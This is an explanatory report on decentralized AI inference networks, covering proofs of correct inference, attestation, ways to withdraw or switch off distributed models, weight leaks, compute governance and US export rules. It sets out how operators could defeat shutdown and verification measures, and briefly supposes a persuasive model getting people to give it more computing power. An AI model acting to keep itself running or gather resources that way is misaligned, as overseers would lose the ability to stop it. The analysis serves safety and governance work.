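*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds at its usual batch size.

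Proving that a node used the right model still takes too much computation to do for every answer. A network could ask for proofs of 1% of its answers, choosing them at random after the nodes had sent them. This would add about 72% to the GPU time. It would soon expose a node that regularly used the wrong model, but a node that cheated once would have a 99% chance of escaping. Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation that checks require. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods for protecting privacy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes proofs that take less work to produce.

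FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens per request, which is too short for most long conversations or documents. It works on batches of finished answers, and a batch of 24 takes almost four minutes, so the proof can't stop a harmful answer from reaching the user. The team used the proof-checking language Lean to prove the protocol's main security properties, but Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

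### What a proof covers

A proof that the right weights produced an answer shows that the node hasn't removed the refusals trained into the model. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* says an auditor could also use such a proof to check whether the running model is the one that evaluators tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

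To cover filters as well, the provider would need to commit to each one and prove that it ran, or run the filters on its own gateway.

Proofs also provide no information about answers that come without them. An operator with a readable copy of the model could produce valid proofs for paying customers while using other machines to answer dangerous requests. To confirm that a chip served only approved models, regulators would have to account for all its computing time, not just the answers its owner chose to submit.

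Most importantly for a closed model, FlashProve doesn't hide the weights from the operator who produces the proof. Its software reads them from the machine's ordinary memory and needs about 290 GB of it. It is designed for a provider that already has the weights and wants to convince someone who doesn't. A network would still need attested hardware or secret sharing to protect the weights. No single node would have the whole model, so FlashProve would need changes to work with shards or secret shares.

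Attestation adds much less overhead and can cover the model, filters and permit checks together, since all are part of the software that the processor fingerprints. However, someone with a stolen signing key can forge an attestation, while FlashProve's guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the operator's hardware. A developer could use attestation all the time and rerun a sample of answers to catch nodes that forge it.

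### Turning the model off

A developer can stop issuing permits within seconds. This ends the service for ordinary customers under every hosting method, but operators who already have a working copy can ignore it. The other options differ in how much they depend on the operators:

| Action | Can the developer confirm that it worked? | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking operators to delete readable shards | No | Enough operators keep their copies |
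| Asking operators to delete secret shares | No | Enough operators keep and combine them |
| Refusing new randomness for secret sharing | Only that it stopped sending it | All the nodes in a group reuse old randomness |
| Refusing the decryption key to attested nodes | Yes, for nodes that don't have it yet | The weights are already in memory |
| Letting an attested node's permission expire | Yes, if the hardware is secure | The operator has extracted the key or weights |
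| Switching off a shard that the developer kept | Yes | Thieves train a replacement |

**Readable shards.** Nobody can prove that they have deleted a file, because they could have copied it first. Likewise, Kang points out that when a provider promises not to keep customers' data, users have no evidence that its software enforces the promise. After Dragos's investigation, OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints (connections to particular models at particular providers) from its list of those eligible for requests that require this promise.

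Deletion can still work if enough operators cooperate, because the rest can rebuild the model only if they hold at least one copy of every shard. Suppose a network has four copies of each of six shards, and each operator holds one copy and has an independent 10% chance of keeping it. The chance that a complete model survives is (1 − 0.9⁴)⁶, or about 0.2%. With 100 copies of each shard, it is over 99.9%. Withdrawal therefore gets harder as the model becomes more popular and more operators host it.

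Repeatedly changing the shards doesn't ensure that the model can be withdrawn. If the network stops changing them, the latest versions still work together, so operators who refuse to delete them can keep running the model.

With secret shares, a developer that acts as the dealer supplies fresh random numbers for every calculation. GLM-5.2 would need about 5 GB of these numbers per token, so a 1 TB drive would hold enough for only about 200 tokens. The developer could keep the supply small so that the model would stop soon after deliveries ended.

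This depends on at least one node in the group following the rules. Reusing old random numbers still gives correct answers, and the only drawback is that it may reveal something about the hidden values. If every operator wants to continue, they won't mind that. They could also generate new random numbers together, or combine their shares and run the model normally.

In PUMA the nodes generate their own masks, so the developer has nothing to withhold. One honest node can still stop a group of three by leaving, unless the other two combine their shares. If two of the three delete their shares, the third can never recover the weights, but the developer can't verify the deletion.

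On attested hardware, refusing the key prevents new or restarted nodes from running the model. For nodes that are already running, the loader could require a new permit every ten minutes and erase the weights if none arrived, so an operator who disconnected the machine would lose the model. The loader would need a clock that the operator can't alter, or it could answer only requests that carry a fresh permit. Because the developer approved the loader's code, attestation would show that these rules were in force. This could meet Anthropic's 90-minute benchmark, but only on hardware whose security the operator hasn't broken.

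The developer could run one of six shards on its own servers and distribute the other five. It would do about a sixth of the computation, every token would pass through its machines, and it could stop the model by switching them off. This is the most dependable way to shut down a model split into readable shards. But operators would hold five-sixths of the weights, and those running the shards on either side of the developer's could record its inputs and outputs to train a replacement. For a frontier model, that may give them too much of a head start on rebuilding it.

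Operators may also keep the old version of the model after an update. Sending the new version takes anywhere from minutes for a readable shard to more than a day for PUMA's secret shares. If a developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it should change the filters on its gateway before sending a new version.

### Protocol Learning and the no-off problem

Some people want a network in which no single company can turn the model off. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposes that many participants train a model together and own shares of it in proportion to the computing they contribute. Owners could sell access to the model, but extracting a usable copy would take at least as much computing as training it from scratch. Long works at Pluralis, whose changing shards are an attempt to build part of this system.

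Long expects payment to attract far more computing power than volunteering does. Bitcoin mining used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times what 350,000 H100 chips would draw at full power. Long also claims several benefits from shared ownership:

- Power would be less concentrated in a few companies, and competitors would have more reason to cooperate than to race.
- Smaller countries and their citizens could own part of a frontier model and influence its design without building their own.
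- The training data and methods would be public, so users could look for dangerous behavior that someone had deliberately built in.
- Removing the model's safeguards would require agreement among the participants, whereas anyone can remove them from an open model.

Long recognises that the same arrangement makes the model hard to stop, and calls this the "No-Off Problem". A few people can cut the power to a company's data centers, but a decentralized model keeps running as long as enough nodes remain to hold all of it. Participants lose their income if they leave, and newcomers can replace them. A model that was good at influencing people might persuade them to provide it with more computing power.

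Outsiders could disrupt training by joining the network and contributing bad results, but Long notes that good verification would defeat this. Checks like VeriLLM's would likewise identify inference nodes that deliberately returned wrong answers. Long concludes that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option left.

Long nevertheless argues that Protocol Learning's openness and shared control would reduce the overall risk from frontier AI. Some of these benefits are plausible. A company can abuse its power to switch off a model that people depend on, though open models, like those built through Protocol Learning, also have no off switch. But publishing the training data wouldn't remove the risk of hidden dangerous behavior, contrary to Long's claim, because researchers can't reliably predict everything a model will learn from its data. Shared control also protects the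 public only if the owners vote for safety when it costs them money.

The lack of an off switch disqualifies a decentralized network from hosting a model that could help someone kill large numbers of people. The developer might discover the danger only after release, and a vote among thousands of owners would be a poor substitute for stopping the model within 90 minutes. The participants could give one organisation an emergency switch that they couldn't override, but that organisation would then have much of the power that Long wants to take away from today's AI companies.

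## Judging the effect on the spread of withheld models

A withheld model is a closed model that its developer or a government keeps from general use because of what it can do. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only, is an example. A decentralized network could help such a model spread if a developer hosted it there and operators copied it, or if someone uploaded weights stolen elsewhere. Nodes could also keep serving an open model that a government restricted after its release.

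The effect in each case is how much the network adds to what people can already do. File sharing spreads weights for free, and anyone with a copy can run the model on rented GPUs.

### What happened after earlier leaks

In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. The weights spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading a file also share pieces of it with others. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

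Decentralized inference played no part in that leak, but it later made the model easier to use. In mid-2023, Petals offered LLaMA-65B, the largest version, with a notice that Meta allowed only non-commercial use. This let people try a model too big for their own computers. The weights had already been circulating for months, so Petals added little beyond convenience.

The other leak that RAND may have counted came from a Mistral customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a company with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model. An operator with a readable copy of a closed model would be in much the same position as that employee, except that the developer might not know the operator's name.

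These leaked models were much smaller than today's best. LLaMA-65B takes 130 GB at 16 bits per parameter, compared with 1.5 TB for GLM-5.2. Fewer people could run a leaked frontier model at home, so a network that ran it for them would matter more than Petals did in 2023.

### A hosted model that leaks

If a developer puts a closed model on a network and operators copy it, the network is the source of the leak, because file sharing can't spread weights that only the developer and its hosts have. The added risk depends on the hosting method. If a permissionless network gives its nodes readable shards, an attacker with very few nodes could probably collect the whole model within weeks. With attested hardware in guarded buildings run by known companies, the risk may be close to that of an ordinary cloud.

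A thief might not publish the model. An intelligence service or a criminal gang could gain more by keeping it secret, and the developer might never learn of the theft. A public leak gives more people access to the model, but it also warns the developer and the people whom misuse might harm.

This is also the easiest kind of spread to prevent, because it starts with a developer's decision. There are few frontier developers, governments know who they are, and the possible savings give developers little reason to take the risk.

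### Stolen weights that someone uploads

A thief who has a model's weights doesn't need a decentralized network to distribute them. Each recipient could download a model the size of GLM-5.2 overnight and run it on rented GPUs for about $9 an hour. A company that rents out whole machines doesn't need to know which model a customer is running.

On a network, the same person could pay by the token and skip the setup. At GLM-5.2's June price, 100,000 tokens of output, about the length of a novel, would cost 44 cents. That is cheaper and easier than renting the GPUs for an hour, but needing $9 and some technical skill wouldn't stop anyone with a serious plan.

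Hiding the model's source may be a bigger advantage to a thief. If the protected hardware on Chutes or Targon works as intended, the operator can't recognise a stolen model running on it. The thief could rename the model and sell access to it. The developer could buy access and compare the answers with its own model's, but it would first have to suspect the service.

A thief who wants to make money would have less reason to upload the weights in readable form, since every operator who received a copy could become a competitor. A state that had stolen a model for its own use would have even less reason to put it on a network.

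### An open model that a government restricts

Delphi Digital begins its survey of decentralized inference with an imagined example in which Z.ai releases GLM-6, an open model as capable as Mythos on the major benchmarks. The US government can't recall the weights, so it bans companies from serving or using the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft refuse to host it, and OpenRouter and other gateways agree not to list it. GitHub and, eventually, Hugging Face remove all traces of it. By then thousands of copies exist, and decentralized networks serve them.

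Delphi Digital calls this outcome inevitable. The LLaMA leak supports the claim that the copies would survive, but it's less clear that decentralized networks would be the main way to use them. A US ban wouldn't bind hosts in other countries, and Americans who had the weights could still run them on rented GPUs. The networks would matter most if many governments acted together, or if cloud companies began checking which models their customers ran.

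Some operators would probably be willing to host withheld models. The team behind Dolphin, a family of uncensored open models with over five million downloads, runs a network on which gamers and other GPU owners serve models. By the team's own figures, the network has generated over 3.2 billion tokens and can sustain about 9,400 per second. These models aren't stolen, but Delphi Digital notes that they meet a demand the leading AI companies are unlikely to serve.

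### What compute governance can and cannot see

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centers it needs. It is practical because only a few companies make advanced chips, the largest clusters are hard to hide, and chip sellers and cloud companies can identify their customers. The think tank FDD (2025) lists chips, the networks that link them and advanced memory among the best targets for export controls. It argues that well-designed controls can delay China in training and using frontier AI.

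Large data centers are conspicuous. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites a common definition of "hyperscale" as 100 megawatts or more, enough to power about 80,000 American households. It reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft control most of the world's hyperscale infrastructure. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would draw 240 megawatts at full power.

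Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights fit on one Mac with 512 GB of memory, five H100s or sixteen gaming cards with 24 GB each, although running the model takes some additional memory. Shard used seven workstation cards in six US states. At 400 watts per machine, they would draw 2.8 kilowatts in total, and no single home's electricity use would look unusual. Their traffic is encrypted, and each user accounts for about as much of it as a high-definition video stream.

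Training a model like GLM-5.2 on 20 trillion tokens would take about as much computation as generating 60 trillion tokens, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. At 2.6 million tokens a day, Shard would need about 63,000 years to generate that many. Chip controls can therefore slow the creation of a frontier model much more than the use of a copy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that more efficient models and software are making AI available on more kinds of devices, which will weaken the controls further.

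Scattered nodes still serve few people, and serve them slowly. If each user needs 10,000 tokens a day, Shard could serve 260 people, provided they took turns perfectly. A million users would need about 27,000 GPUs, and volunteers are unlikely to supply that many. Long points out that Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion calculations per second) in March 2020, with over two million devices. The chips Meta planned to buy have a theoretical peak of roughly 350 exaFLOPS.

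This matters most for harms that require many users, such as a flood of fraud. Someone seeking help with a weapon needs only one copy, and Shard can write more in a day than a person could read in five days of nonstop reading. But the person seeking that help could probably rent the GPUs too, so the network may not change much in either case.

Chutes processes nearly 40,000 times as many tokens a day as Shard could, but it depends on a central server and gets customers through OpenRouter, which gives a government two obvious places to intervene. Networks without such weak points, like Shard and Mesh LLM's public mesh, are harder to shut down but have shown far less capacity. A network that combined large capacity with no central control would be a bigger problem for compute governance than any network operating now.

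### US rules on weights, access and chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a control on exporting the weights of certain closed models. It was part of a wider rule on AI exports, and most companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The control didn't cover published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption because it leaves most open models outside the control.

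The US export control on closed model weights never had any practical effect. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce the rule that contained the control. BIS formally removed the control on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026), so closed weights no longer have their own category on the US control list.

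Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had found another way to restrict particular models. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Froman 2026, *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

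The department lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026).

The legal basis for the June order is uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that when people abroad use a model hosted in the United States, the weights never leave the country. BIS had long said that letting foreigners use hosted software was not an export if they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces a related position on cloud and grid computing to 2009.

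Whatever its legal basis, a similar order would be much harder to follow on a decentralized network. Anthropic could disable the models because it controlled access to them. A permissionless network has no record of its users' or operators' nationalities, and some foreign operators might already hold part of the model.

The November 2026 rule also restricts remote access, but to chips rather than models. Companies now need a license to export advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a score based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. Compute Law Blog reports that BIS reviews some chip exports to China case by case if each chip scores below 21,000. About 570 chips at that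 limit would reach the new threshold, while seven, the number in Shard, would reach 1.2% of it.

A large network might exceed the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A network that spreads requests over thousands of machines does something similar, although it's unclear whether a server in someone's home would count as a data center. Only computing for companies from the listed places counts towards the total.

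The rule also applies to anyone who changes how they use chips after the original export, even if they had no part in that export. In principle, this could include an overseas operator who joined a network that served Chinese companies. Operators on an anonymous network wouldn't normally know who the customers were, but deliberately not finding out would be risky, because US export rules count willful avoidance of facts as knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers.

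### Would sending shards or secret shares abroad be an export?

A transfer can be an export without needing a license. BIS removed the category for closed weights, so a developer might not need a license for most destinations. But the Commerce Department could demand one for a particular model, as it did in June. Developers also can't easily predict which models the government will want to restrict. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration had not published its framework for frontier models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

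Sending a readable shard to a foreign node looks like an export. BIS has long treated sending software code abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export, and it would probably treat weights the same way. If BIS exempted shards because one-sixth of a model can't answer questions by itself, as a developer might argue, anyone could avoid the controls by sending six parts separately.

Secret shares are a harder case because one share reveals nothing about the weights, so the developer could argue that the foreign operator had received only random numbers. That argument fails if enough shares go abroad to reconstruct the model, and in PUMA any two of the three nodes hold enough. It would be stronger if reconstruction required every share and one stayed in the United States. Even then, foreigners could use the model through the network, and in June the Commerce Department treated that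 kind of access as an export.

With attested hardware, the developer sends encrypted weights. US export rules exempt some end-to-end encrypted transfers if nobody else receives the means to decrypt them, but here the developer later sends the key to an enclave abroad. The developer could argue that the enclave keeps the key from the operator. That argument would be hard to defend if the machine were in the operator's home, where an attack like TEE.fail could extract the secrets.

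BIS could settle these questions by issuing formal guidance. Until it does, a developer should ask for a written opinion before sending any form of a frontier model's weights to foreign nodes.

### Censorship and concentrated power

The June shutdown shows why some people want AI that no government can switch off. Because of one letter, every customer lost access to two leading models, including customers in countries that had no say in the decision. Long raises a similar objection to regulation by the few countries that develop frontier models, since most users will live elsewhere.

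Long also worries about the power of developers. If most students learn from AI tutors built on a handful of models, the companies behind those models could influence how a generation thinks about politics and economics while keeping their training methods secret. Delphi Digital describes decentralized inference as a hedge against both governments and AI companies that withhold models. Long works for a company building a decentralized network, and the Delphi Digital survey's author owns tokens in some of the projects it covers, so both could profit if these arguments persuade people.

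A network can only preserve access to models whose weights its operators already have, so it couldn't have restored access to Mythos 5 in June. Open weights provide most of the protection against censorship, and a network extends that protection to people who can't afford the hardware. This benefit is limited because scattered nodes can serve only a few of those people so far.

The case against these networks is strongest for models that could help someone kill large numbers of people, because the developer could no longer control who used them or how. The Delphi Digital survey says a harmful model would remain available anyway, though it doesn't suggest that people should simply accept such a model. Its continued availability is a reason to prevent its release rather than to make it easier to use.

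Banning a model no more dangerous than those already available would do little for safety, so the concern about censorship should usually take priority. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the June restrictions were hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But if a model would make mass killing substantially easier, one successful misuse could outweigh the benefits of wider access.

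Many models will fall between these extremes. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps both attackers and the people who fix the flaws. A government may also have political or commercial motives for restricting a model. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. These protections would make it easier to challenge a ban that had little to do with safety.

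### Measures and whom they would reach

| Measure | Whom it would reach | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban developers from putting dangerous closed models on permissionless networks | The few frontier developers | Thieves and developers of open models |
| Require identity checks for operators | Companies that run networks and pay operators | Volunteers on networks that no company runs |
| Require networks to remove restricted models from their catalogues | Chutes, OpenRouter and similar services | Networks with no central catalogue, and people who rename a model |
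| Make coordinators block restricted models | Companies whose servers assign requests to nodes | Groups that run their own coordinator |

The ban on developers would be the easiest to enforce and would impose the least on everyone else. It could exempt networks that meet a high security standard, such as a group of approved companies with guarded data centers.

Identity checks for operators would make it harder for one attacker to join under many names. Darkbloom could start with Stripe, the payments company it already uses to pay operators. Export licensing offers a precedent for checking who uses advanced chips. A company seeking to send certain chips to China must describe the buyer's customer checks to BIS and list intended remote users in several countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

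Checking users' identities could serve a different purpose by helping authorities trace misuse. According to an article in Just Security, requiring identity checks for open models would destroy the openness that makes them valuable and do little about domestic misuse. This objection is strongest when the checks apply to downloading weights. A paid service that runs a dangerous model for strangers has less reason to let them stay anonymous, although checks there would still deter people with good reasons for privacy, such as dissidents.

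Rules on catalogues and coordinators would cover more of today's capacity. Chutes' central server already checks nodes' model files, so it could also look for files that match a restricted model. Compressing or slightly changing the weights would prevent an exact match, and private deployments would be harder to inspect. The rules should also require a network to investigate credible reports from developers, who can recognise their own models better than an operator.

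Other projects have no obvious company to regulate. On AntSeed, a marketplace for inference, listings need no central approval and requests don't pass through company servers. Mesh LLM's nodes find each other through Nostr, an open messaging protocol. Shard's code is public, so anyone can start another coordinator. Governments could still prosecute individual operators, and Compute Law Blog puts the maximum civil penalty for an export violation at $374,474. The threat of penalties might deter an American hobbyist who knew the law, but it would have little effect on an anonymous operator abroad.

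Strict rules on large networks could also push some users towards these smaller ones, where slower service would discourage casual use more than determined misuse. If an open model has dangerous capabilities, testing it before release would therefore do much more to prevent misuse than regulating networks afterwards, when people may already have thousands of copies.
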